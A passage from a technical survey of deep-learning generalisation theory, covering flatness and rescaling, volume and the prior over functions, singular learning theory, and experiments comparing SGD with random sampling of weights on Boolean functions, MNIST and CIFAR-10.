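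Dinh and colleagues showed that ReLU networks of any size can also be rescaled without changing the function they compute. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weighted sum by a positive factor α multiplies its output by α. One can therefore multiply all weights and thresholds that feed a hidden layer by α, divide the weights that leave it by α, and get the same output for every input. This changes the derivatives of the loss, so a suitable α can make the same function look arbitrarily sharp. Tanh units don't scale in this way, so the objection doesn't apply directly to tanh networks.

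Flatness is therefore not a property of the function. It may still be informative about the solutions that training finds, because training rarely finds strongly rescaled ones. For the two-weight loss, gradient descent with very small steps never changes w1² − w2², since both squares change at the same rate. To end at (10, 0.1), a run has to start with w1 at least about 10 in absolute value. If the starting weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, fewer than one start in 10^22 meets this condition. In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, rescaling greatly increased the sharpness, but the sharpness soon fell back when training continued.

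Several groups have proposed flatness measures that rescaling does not affect. The main idea is to multiply the Hessian eigenvalues of each layer by the squared length of that layer's weight vector. In the two-weight example, the second derivative with respect to w1 is w2², and multiplying it by w1² gives w1²w2², which equals 1 at every solution.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the measure stays the same only if one rescales a whole layer at once. Rescaling a single hidden unit can change it. Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights u1 and u2 and outgoing weights v1 and v2, and the output is u1v1 + u2v2. For a squared-error loss, the measure for the first layer is (u1² + u2²)(v1² + v2²), which is 4 if all weights are 1. Multiplying both incoming weights by 10 and dividing both outgoing weights by 10 leaves it at 4. Doing this to only the first unit raises it to about 102, although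 the output still does not change.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, still describes this general problem as unsolved. Scaling each weight by its own size, as in the last row of the table, is a simple remedy for rescaling specifically. Multiplying each entry of the Hessian by its two corresponding weights cancels out any rescaling of layers or units. But a weight of exactly zero then contributes nothing, however steeply the loss rises when that weight moves.

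Rescaling the weights can change local volume as well as curvature. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) considers the region reachable from a solution along straight lines of low loss. In its example, the volume of this region is the same before and after rescaling, and the paper takes this as a sign that volume is more robust than other flatness measures. In general, whether the volume changes depends on how many weights each layer has. The n = 7 network has 320 weights and thresholds feeding its first hidden layer and 1,600 weights leaving it. Doubling the values of the 320 and halving those of the 1,600 multiplies the unweighted volume by 2^(−1280), or about 10^(−385). The prior P(f) stays the same under rescaling because it adds up all the weight settings that compute f, wherever they lie.

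### Solutions that form surfaces

Zero eigenvalues like the one in the two-weight example are normal in large networks. With squared-error loss, each training example imposes one equation on the weights, so the solutions for m examples usually form a surface with at least N − m dimensions. If the n = 7 network learns all 128 rows, this surface has at least 1,873 dimensions. The loss is constant along the surface, so its curvature in those directions is zero and the quadratic formula gives every solution an infinite volume.

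In the two-weight example, the volume is infinite. The weights for which w1w2 is between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip along the curve of solutions, and the strip narrows too slowly as w1 grows for its area to be finite. Volume can also be infinite simply because some weights have no effect. Scherlis and Belrose found that several pixels were never used in their test images of digits, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value. Weighting the volume by the initialization distribution, as P(f) does, keeps it finite.

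Suppose the solutions form a surface, with r positive eigenvalues across it and zero eigenvalues along it. The region with loss below ε then has a thickness proportional to √ε in each of the r curved directions, so its volume within a bounded part of weight space shrinks as ε^(r/2). For small enough ε, the low-loss region is therefore larger around a surface with fewer curved directions, whatever the sizes of the positive eigenvalues.

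### Inputs that the network stops distinguishing

The blog post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* offers a reason why some solutions have fewer curved directions than others. For each training input i, let g_i be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the Hessian at a perfect fit is

H = g_1g_1ᵀ + ... + g_mg_mᵀ.

A direction has zero curvature exactly when it is perpendicular to all of these gradients. The number of curved directions therefore equals the number of linearly independent gradients, which is less than m if some gradients are linear combinations of others.

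According to the post, this usually happens because the network discards the information that distinguishes some inputs. Suppose s inputs produce identical values in some hidden layer. The later layers then compute the same values for all s inputs, so the inputs' gradients agree for all later weights and can differ only for the earlier ones. If there are fewer than s − 1 earlier weights, some of the gradients must be linearly dependent. ReLU units strengthen the effect, because a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back to the weights that feed it.

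Constant functions are an extreme case. If every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero on all 128 rows, the network's output is just its final threshold. Small changes to the other weights have no effect, so all 128 gradients are the same, which leaves one curved direction and 2,000 flat ones. If the units are on for only a few exceptional rows, each of those rows adds at most one curved direction. By the rule V ∝ ε^(r/2), each extra curved direction divides the volume by ten at ε = 0.01. This calculation ignores the constant factors and the many other ways to compute the same function, but it agrees with the high priors of nearly constant functions.

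Early experiments gave the theory little support. The post reports that in networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, the dimension of the solution surface seemed to be a poor predictor of which solution training would find. According to a later update, networks with more spare parameters were less likely to end at solutions with dependent gradients. The post's author guesses that this is because these networks have many more of the less flat solutions.

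Commenters objected that dependent gradients can have causes other than discarded information, and the author agreed that the link between the two is only suggestive. Dependent gradients also make a larger solution surface possible without guaranteeing one, because terms above second order may still raise the loss in the extra directions.

A Boolean function's truth table fixes only the sign of each output, so a small change to the weights usually leaves all 128 labels unchanged. The weights that compute f therefore fill a region with the full 2,001 dimensions, just as the weights that compute OR fill a quarter of the plane in the two-input perceptron. The solution surfaces for squared error lie inside these regions, and the surfaces' dimension does not determine P(f).

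### Volume near singular points

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with solutions where the quadratic approximation fails. Instead of counting curved directions, it asks how quickly the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the loss limit ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ~ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is N/2 if all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, and r/2 if the solutions form a smooth surface with r curved directions. At other points it can be lower than one would expect from the Hessian. The table below gives the low-loss area for four losses with two weights, where each weight is between −1 and 1.

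| Loss | λ | Area with loss below 10^(−8) |
|---|---|---|
| θ1² + θ2² | 1 | 3.1 × 10^(−8) |
| θ1² | 1/2 | 4 × 10^(−4) |
| θ1²θ2² | 1/2, with an extra logarithmic factor | 4.1 × 10^(−3) |
| θ1⁴ | 1/4 | 4 × 10^(−2) |

The losses θ1² and θ1⁴ have the same line of solutions, but the low-loss area is 100 times larger for θ1⁴, whose Hessian is zero along the whole line.

An online discussion under the post *My impression of singular learning theory* considered the loss θ1²θ2². Its solutions form two lines that cross at (0, 0), where the Hessian vanishes. Near-optimal weights are concentrated around the crossing. In the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the part where both are between −0.1 and 0.1 contains only 10% of the length of the two lines, but 55% of the area with loss below 10^(−8) and 76% of the area with loss below 10^(−16). Bayesian sampling with enough data would therefore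 almost always pick weights near the crossing.

The participants disagreed about whether this matters for neural networks. The post's author argued that counting the weight settings that compute each function is enough, and that the theory of singular points adds no new predictions. On this view, it doesn't matter which solution on the two lines training reaches, because they all compute the same function. Another participant replied that it could matter if training stops early, because weights near the crossing are more likely to compute almost the right function. A third saw no mechanism that would draw SGD towards such points.

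For this loss, the third participant's doubt is justified, at least without noise. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps θ1² − θ2² constant, so it reaches the crossing only from starts where the two weights have equal size. If the starts are uniform over the square, about 3.5% of runs end within 0.1 of the crossing, compared with 10% if the end points were spread evenly along the lines and 55% for random weights with loss below 10^(−8).

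Random noise could eventually move the weights along the lines and bring their distribution closer to the Bayesian one, and the post assumes that this happens in SGD. Scherlis and Belrose note that this requires equally strong noise in all directions, whereas in practice SGD noise is stronger in directions of steep curvature. Results about Bayesian sampling near singular points therefore don't carry over to SGD without further argument.

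How singular a solution looks also depends on what one holds fixed. For a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose measured the region of weights that leave the model's predictions on sample texts almost unchanged. Its volume shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), as it would for a quadratic bowl. Estimates of λ based on the training loss are lower than N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the estimates differ because keeping the predictions fixed is a stricter condition than keeping the loss low, or because their Gaussian weighting limits how much very flat directions can contribute to the volume.

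### Flatness and the prior at n = 7

Zhang and colleagues compared flatness with volume on seven-bit functions, using a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They estimated the prior from 10^8 random draws, with a standard deviation of 1 for the weights and 0.1 for the thresholds. They trained the network with SGD from the same starting distribution and kept the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often with no errors on the 128 rows. For these functions, they measured sharpness in a box of size 10^(−4).

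The logarithm of flatness correlated fairly well with the prior. The two constant functions had the highest priors and were also the flattest. Measuring flatness by the largest Hessian eigenvalue instead of the box gave a very similar result. The eigenvalue is useful because a network whose training stops as soon as it makes no errors may still be on a slope, where the loss increase in such a small box is partly due to the slope rather than the curvature.

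Most of the 1,000 functions are constant except on a few rows. They form two bands on the plot of flatness against the prior, one for functions with an even number of exceptions and one for functions with an odd number. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to a discontinuity of Boolean functions but do not explain it further. One possible reason is that a function with an odd number of 1s must depend on all seven input bits. If it did not depend on one of them, the inputs with output 1 would come in pairs that differ only in that bit, so their number would be even. A function with an even number of exceptions need not depend on every bit, which may leave the weights attached to the unused bits freer to move.

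The paper misprints the number of seven-bit functions as 3.4 × 10^34 instead of 3.4 × 10^38. Its appendix gives the correct order of magnitude, but Zhang's thesis repeats the misprint. The error does not affect the results.

A more serious gap is that neither the paper, its appendix nor the thesis explains how Zhang and colleagues chose the targets. The 128 rows fully determine the function, so a run that fits them all can only end at its target. How often SGD "found" a function therefore depends on how often that function was the target and how often training succeeded. If the targets came from random networks, for example, the most frequent functions would have high priors before any training. The experiment therefore cannot show that SGD is biased towards some functions over others. The comparison between flatness and the prior is still meaningful, because it uses the frequencies only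 to select the functions.

The selection also limits the range of priors tested. Under Zipf's law, the 1,000th most probable function has a prior of about 10^(−5) and would appear roughly 1,100 times in 10^8 draws. If the selected functions are close to the top 1,000 by prior, they cover about three of the 39 orders of magnitude. Functions with far lower priors would not appear in the sample, so this method cannot show whether flatness still tracks the prior among them.

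### Correlation and cause

The correlation might arise because flatter solutions lie in larger regions, as the quadratic formula suggests. But it could also arise from the number of exceptional rows, since each exception puts another constraint on the weights, which lowers the prior and may make the loss steeper. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because most of the 1,000 functions differ mainly in how many exceptions they have and where.

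Zhang and colleagues also argue that flatness should correlate with generalization for these functions, because the prior does. This is plausible but does not necessarily follow. If flatness had a correlation of 0.7 with the prior, and the prior had a correlation of 0.7 with generalization, flatness and generalization could still be uncorrelated.

More broadly, they think SGD does favour flat minima, but mainly because these have a larger volume. The rescaling argument supports part of this view. Rescaling can change a solution's flatness by any amount without changing the function or its prior, so the flatness at one point can't be what gives a function its volume. In their image experiments, some variants of SGD also broke the link between flatness and the prior. Flatness could still have some influence of its own on which function training finds, in addition to the effect of large volumes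 on the basins of attraction.

The two bands at n = 7 contain functions with equal priors but different flatness, so they could be used to test whether flatness has an effect beyond volume. One could choose a pair with equal priors, one from each band, then select training rows on which the two functions agree and train many networks from random starts. If volume alone mattered, training would find both about equally often. Finding the flatter function consistently more often across many such pairs would be evidence for an effect of flatness.

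## Do training frequencies follow the prior on realistic data?

Researchers can write out a function's full truth table at n = 7, but not for images or text, because nobody can list every possible image or sentence. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues therefore compared training with random sampling using a coarser definition of a function.

### Functions as labels on a test set

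They picked a small test set, usually 100 examples, and counted two networks as the same function if they gave all 100 examples the same labels. With two classes, a function is a string of 100 bits. The training set does not fix any of these bits, so 2^100 functions (about 1.3 × 10^30) fit it. Networks that agree on the 100 test examples may disagree on others, so each of these functions covers a huge number of more detailed ones, and its probability is the sum of theirs.

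The training frequency is still a count over many training runs. Random weights would practically never fit 10,000 labels, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior by approximating the network as infinitely wide. With random weights, the raw outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the network is called a Gaussian process. The architecture and initialization determine how strongly the outputs on any two inputs are correlated, and the correlation is usually high for similar images.

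Suppose the raw outputs on one training image and one test image each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If the training output has to equal 1, the test output has mean 0.8 and standard deviation √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so it is positive with a probability of 91%. With a correlation of 0.2, the probability is only 58%. For a whole training set S with target outputs y, the raw outputs on a test set E have

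mean = K_ES K_SS^(−1) y and covariance = K_EE − K_ES K_SS^(−1) K_SE.

K_SS contains the covariances between training examples, K_EE those between test examples, and K_ES and K_SE those between the two sets. One draw from this distribution gives 100 raw outputs, whose signs define one function.

The formula assumes squared-error loss with targets of −1 and 1. Under cross-entropy loss, it makes more sense to require only that each training output has the correct sign. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, this weaker condition lowers the probability of a positive test output from 91% to 80%. There is no simple exact formula for the probability of meeting thousands of such conditions, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation called expectation propagation, which makes their cross-entropy estimates less accurate.

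### Handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Mingard and colleagues labelled even digits 0 and odd digits 1. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They trained it a million times with SGD on 10,000 images and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process.

The two methods had 913 functions in common, which account for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions make up 90% of the probability under either method. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically agree to within a factor of ten. This is close relative to the range of possible probabilities, since the average posterior probability of all 2^100 functions is about 10^(−30), while a function that appears once in a million runs has an estimated probability of 10^(−6).

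About 23,000 training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws, while only about 400 draws gave functions that training never found. Gradient descent therefore found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, plus some with low posterior probability. Its average test error was slightly higher, at 1.88% against 1.61% for the posterior draws.

Mingard and colleagues built functions with a chosen number of errors by flipping randomly selected test labels, so that they could measure the bias beyond the functions that turn up in samples. The estimated posterior probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its number of errors grew. Only about one function in 10^25 makes three errors or fewer on 100 images, so the probability has to fall steeply for the network to generalize.

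They also noticed that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities for the individual images. This makes the agreement on 913 functions less impressive than it sounds. If training and the posterior misclassify each of the 100 images about equally often, they will automatically agree on all the common functions. The experiment does show that both methods tend to misclassify the same images, and at similar rates.

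### Other data and other training settings

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, each with two classes. For these experiments they used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

| Data | Network | Training examples | Test examples | Mean test error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
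| Clothing | Fully connected | 10,000 | 100 | 2.11% |
| Clothing | Convolutional, which scans the image with small filters | 10,000 | 100 | 2.25% |
| Clothing | Convolutional with max-pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each patch | 10,000 | 100 | 1.96% |
| Film reviews | LSTM, which reads a text word by word | 45,000 | 50 | 4.28% |
| Ionosphere | Fully connected | 301 | 50 | 4.59% |

The probabilities correlated strongly for clothing and less so for the other two. Adding max-pooling made the most common function with a single error more probable under both methods. Here, a change of architecture improves generalization through the prior.

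The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. On MNIST, the functions it produced covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs and 77.5% of the posterior draws. Contrary to what theory might suggest, this idealized version of gradient descent matched real SGD less well than random sampling did. Mingard and colleagues did not know why, but suspected that the infinitely small steps were the cause.

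As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 digits, both distributions concentrated on fewer functions, which made fewer errors, and the correlation between the distributions became clearly stronger.

The training frequencies depend on the optimizer's settings, while the posterior does not. With Adam and cross-entropy loss on MNIST, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Taking steps four times as large with batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had nearly the same frequencies as with batches of 128. With squared error, networks trained on larger batches generalized better.

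Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order, because the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. They offer the prior as an explanation of why networks with too many weights generalize at all, and treat how tuning makes them generalize better as a separate question. That second question may matter more to someone who wants an accurate classifier, because changing the batch size alone more than doubled the error.

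The agreement broke down when they randomized 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods still held 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at one of them. The average error was 13.4% after training and 5.80% under the posterior. With noisy labels, the posterior is less concentrated on a few functions, so differences in volume are less able to outweigh everything else that affects training, as their argument about basins of attraction predicts. The close match on clean digits therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

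They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules. Many genetic sequences fold into the same shape, and evolution tends to find the shapes that random sequences produce most often because those shapes turn up first. Evolution does not have to reach an equilibrium for this to happen, and neither do training runs that stop at zero error. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument for noisy gradient methods and adds that training reaches the rarer functions only when there is enough data to single them out.

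The method is impractical for test sets much larger than these. If errors are independent, a function with a probability of 10^(−3) on 100 images corresponds to functions with probabilities of around 10^(−6) on 200, so doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. Other test sets of the same size gave similar results. Network width is a more basic restriction, because the Gaussian-process estimate is reliable only for wide layers. For narrower networks, one has to sample the weights themselves.

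### Guess and Check on images

Guess and Check works for networks of any width. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues applied it to LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, using 2 to 32 training images from two classes. The network could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, yet random weights that fitted the training images generalized about as well as weights found by SGD. From this they proposed the volume hypothesis.

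Chiang and colleagues' comparison held only between networks with a similar loss, after they had normalized the weights. They acknowledged in a talk on the work that SGD would otherwise do much better, since most networks from Guess and Check have a higher loss. They also tried other gradient-free searches on larger training sets, and these too generalized about as well as SGD. But these searches move step by step through weight space, so they do not measure volume.

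Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie between SGD and Guess and Check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the raw outputs large. Once such a network gets every training label right, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for Guess and Check. SGD reached 96.3% from the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use.

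Smaller weights did not improve Guess and Check, because the scale of the weights does not affect the prior of this ReLU network. The prior therefore cannot explain the difference between 83.6% and 96.3%.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of three types of network. Wider networks generalized better after SGD, but width made almost no difference to Guess and Check. Deeper networks generalized worse with Guess and Check, and either worse or equally well with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm of depth to the architecture, but stress that this applies to very small training sets. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps Guess and Check among networks with a similar loss, but Peleg and Hein found the opposite trend when they normalized the loss differently.

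### What theory says about width and depth

Alexander and colleagues studied width and depth in matrix factorization. The task is to recover a matrix from partial information, and the model is a product of several weight matrices. For example, if a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, x) has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so x must be 6.

Now suppose the model is the product of a random 2 by k matrix and a random k by 2 matrix. With k = 1, the product always has rank one, so any weights that fit the three known entries give x = 6. As k grows, each entry becomes a sum of many independent terms, and the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables. The known entries then carry no information about x. Alexander and colleagues proved that Guess and Check therefore gets worse as the width k increases, until it is no better than chance. They describe this as the first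 standard setting in which Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent.

A factorization also becomes a Gaussian process in the infinite-width limit. That kind of limit worked well on digits because the outputs on similar images are correlated, so the training labels help predict the test labels. In the factorization, the correlation between any two entries is zero, so the known entries don't help predict the others. An infinitely wide network can therefore have a good prior for one task and a useless one for another.

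Depth has the opposite effect in their model, and they proved that Guess and Check improves as the number of matrices grows. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank one. This helps if the true matrix has low rank, just as a bias towards simple truth tables helps with simple targets. The result is compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth hurts on small sets of images, where the functions that deep random networks favour may fit the task less well.

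Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give conditions under which random ReLU networks must generalize. They consider a network of width W and depth D, draw its weights uniformly from all those that fit n training examples, and assume that a much smaller network of width w and depth d could also explain the data. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong is at most about

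w × d × W × D / n,

up to logarithmic factors and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. A network counts as wrong if its output is off by more than a set tolerance.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one. In each layer, w of the W units copy the small network, which restricts the roughly wW weights leading into them. The other units can have almost any weights, as long as they don't affect the copied units. Across D layers, only about wWD of the W²D weights have to take particular values, so a large volume of networks compute nearly the right function. Networks that fit the examples by accident become rarer with each added example, so with enough examples, most of the networks that fit are nearly correct.

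For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the expression wdWD is 200,000, while the network has about ten million weights. The bound is informative only with more than 200,000 examples, so it does not apply to experiments with 16 images. It also grows with W, so it gives no reason to think that wider networks are better.

Earlier theorems of this kind required weights from a discrete set or restricted the architecture. Madhow and Wang allow continuous weights and some corrupted labels, which the random network must memorize. When a share ε of the labels is corrupted, their bound on the error is about W × ε, so for W = 1,000 the bound is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is corrupted. The theorem shows that generalization does not always require gradient descent, but it does not show that gradient descent finds the same functions as random sampling.

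### Measuring volume with more data

Guess and Check is infeasible for larger training sets. With ten classes and 600 training images, the probability that uniformly random labels are all correct is 10^(−600). Physicists face a similar problem when counting the rare low-energy states of a material, and several groups have borrowed their methods.

Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Here "entropy" means the logarithm of a volume in weight space, not the balance of a truth table. Most of the volume of weights with no training errors had very high test accuracy, and more so in deeper networks.

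In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to four tasks, including house prices and MNIST. They simulated the weights like the atoms of a molecule to estimate the volume of weight space with each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, typical weights generally did better on test data than those SGD found. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it had faded by a width of 1,000.

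Guess and Check had done much worse than SGD, and the volume estimates slightly better. Pakman and colleagues noted that the first result came from at most 32 training images and the second from much larger training sets, so they measured the range in between. They used convolutional networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. A network with N such weights has exactly 2^N possible settings, so volume is a count of settings. Their base model has 75,958 weights. They also used a deeper model with one more convolutional layer and a wider model with twice as many units in its hidden layer.

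They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with A correct training labels and Q correct test labels. An ordinary random walk through the settings would spend nearly all its time at common values of A and Q and never see the rare ones. The Wang-Landau algorithm corrects for this with a running estimate of g:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 everywhere, and choose a factor f, initially e ≈ 2.718.
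2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current accuracies by f, and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root, clear the record of visits and continue.

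Each visit to a combination raises its estimate and makes the walk less likely to return. If one combination contains a thousand times as many settings as another, the walk visits both equally often only when the larger one's estimate is a thousand times higher. Equally frequent visits therefore mean that the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Shrinking the factor f makes the estimates more precise, and Pakman and colleagues stopped when the logarithm of f fell below 2^(−17).

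To save time, they considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range about ten percentage points wide around the peak. They divided this range among four or six walks, which occasionally exchanged their weights. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks.

Among settings with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy fell very quickly on both sides of the peak. A randomly drawn setting would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak, so Pakman and colleagues used the peak as the accuracy of random sampling. They compared it with the accuracy of gradient descent on the same networks, trained with a method that updates a continuous copy of each weight but runs the network with only the copy's sign. The results below compare the two for the base model, using full-batch gradient descent, which uses all training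 images at every step.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

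The gap shrank with more data in most cases, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, while the architecture matters increasingly as data accumulate. The deeper model on MNIST was an exception, with a gap that fell from 25.7 points at 30 images to 8.3 at 300, then rose to 12.6 at 600. When measured against mini-batch SGD, the gap also widened slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of model and data set, although SGD's accuracy often varied by several points between runs.

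The trend also depends on how one measures the advantage. Both accuracies approach 100% with more data, which tends to narrow the gap in percentage points. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600 (last column). By that measure, gradient descent's advantage grew on MNIST and shrank only on Fashion-MNIST.

Random sampling did not catch up with gradient descent in any of these experiments, so the proposed reconciliation with Yang and colleagues relies on the trend continuing well beyond 600 images. The near-equal errors that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 digits are consistent with this, but those networks had continuous weights, much wider layers and only two classes.

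More data also made the peak narrower, so different random solutions became more alike in test accuracy. Wider networks generally did a little better under random sampling, and depth had mixed effects, whereas Peleg and Hein had found no benefit from width and consistent harm from depth. Pakman and colleagues attributed the differences to the particular networks and data.

They also object to the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation. Whether a set of weights generalizes well depends on the target, which the training set does not fully determine, so "most solutions generalize" can't be true of a network alone. They prefer to start from the bias towards simple functions, which is a property of the network and its initialization. In their view, this bias leads to a large volume of good solutions when the target is simple.

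### Does training forget where it started?

If gradient descent resembled random sampling from the initialization distribution, that distribution would affect the outcome only through the prior. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the final network depends on the scale of the starting weights. They trained ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They varied the scale from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured the difference between the best and worst average test accuracy.

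With small steps and batches of 128 images, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels at every scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of about 26.5 points. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. The spread was 4.3 points with Adam and similar with two other adaptive methods. A standard, well-tuned version of SGD, with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, had no measurable spread and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

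Das and colleagues explain this with quantities that gradient descent conserves when its steps are very small, such as w1² − w2² in the two-weight network. Because these quantities are conserved, the result of training still depends on the initialization. Noisy finite steps, weight decay and adaptive step sizes can each remove this dependence. For K steps of size η, batches of b examples and weight decay λ, their effects grow as Kη²/b, Kηλ and Kη, respectively. The dependence should fade once one of these numbers is well above 1.

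| SGD settings | Relevant quantity | Value | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 128, η = 0.001, 300 passes | Kη²/b | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| Same, 5,000 passes | Kη²/b | 0.012 | about 26 points |
| Batch 16, η = 0.01 | Kη²/b | 4.7 | 9.7 points |
| Batch 128, η = 0.01, λ = 0.001 | Kηλ | 0.94 | 17.4 points |
| Batch 128, η = 0.01, λ = 0.005 | Kηλ | 4.7 | below 1 point |

The values don't account for how the step size gradually shrinks during training, and the theory behind them covers only simple linear models. They still explain why 5,000 passes made no difference, since even then Kη²/b is only about 0.01.

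Das and colleagues argue from these results that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not the prior. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the scale of the weights hardly affects the prior in these networks. Batch normalization rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size, so multiplying all starting weights by a constant should leave nearly all labels unchanged.

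The constant changes the effective step size. Making normalized weights 25 times larger makes their gradients 25 times smaller, so each SGD step changes the weights 625 times less relative to their size. The spread of 26.5 points is therefore strong evidence that SGD with small steps can give very different results under nearly the same prior. The tanh networks at n = 7 come closer to showing whether training also erases the prior's influence, because changing their scale does alter the prior, and training from the two priors found different functions. Those runs stopped at zero error and were trained without weight decay, which could have erased the difference.

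### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent improves test accuracy most when there are few training examples and training continues after the network fits them all. Peleg and Hein found that SGD then increases the margin, roughly the distance between the training images and the boundary where the predicted label changes. Guess and Check accepts the first weights that fit, whatever their margin. When Peleg and Hein trained networks from Guess and Check further with SGD, test accuracy improved in almost every case, even though the networks already fitted all the training data.

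With 10,000 digits, further training seems to matter less. Mingard and colleagues continued some runs for 64 passes after reaching zero training error, using another variant of SGD, and the frequencies still followed the posterior about as closely. The average test error was 1.53%, near the posterior's 1.61%. With so many examples, most of the functions that fit the data and have a reasonable probability already generalize well, so a larger margin improves generalization less.

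Statistical physicists describe the small-data advantage in terms of rare regions of weight space. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that some regions unusually dense with solutions attract many local search algorithms, and that the solutions there generalize well. If such regions contain only a tiny share of all solutions, random sampling will almost never find them, but training may often end there. A function's training frequency would then depend on how its solutions are arranged as well as on their total volume.

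Gradient descent also does worse than random sampling on some tasks. In "grokking", a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too quickly and freezes into a disordered glass. Gradient-based training gets stuck in solutions that don't generalize, even though those that do have the larger volume. An optimizer based on the Wang-Landau method, which keeps moving between regions, avoided the delay.

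Networks with the same test accuracy can also differ in how much of it they keep after further training. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and then had to memorize new data with wrong answers. Networks sampled from the high-volume solutions kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, dropped to about 75%.

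## Does flatness predict anything on realistic data?

For seven-bit functions, flatter solutions tend to have higher priors. With images, researchers can also test whether flatness predicts test error, because networks that all fit the same training images may differ greatly in their error on new ones. Whether it does depends heavily on how researchers produce the networks they compare.

### Flatness and the prior on images

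Zhang and colleagues used two binary classification tasks. One was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, with 500 training and 1,000 test images. The other was to tell cars from cats in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training and 2,000 test images. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units on both tasks, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 task.

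Ordinary training produces networks with similar test accuracy, which leaves little variation for flatness to predict. The researchers therefore added deliberately mislabelled images to the training data, varying their number from zero to the size of the original training set, and trained each network until it fitted those too. The networks still make no errors on the correctly labelled training images, but their test accuracy drops as the number of mislabelled images grows.

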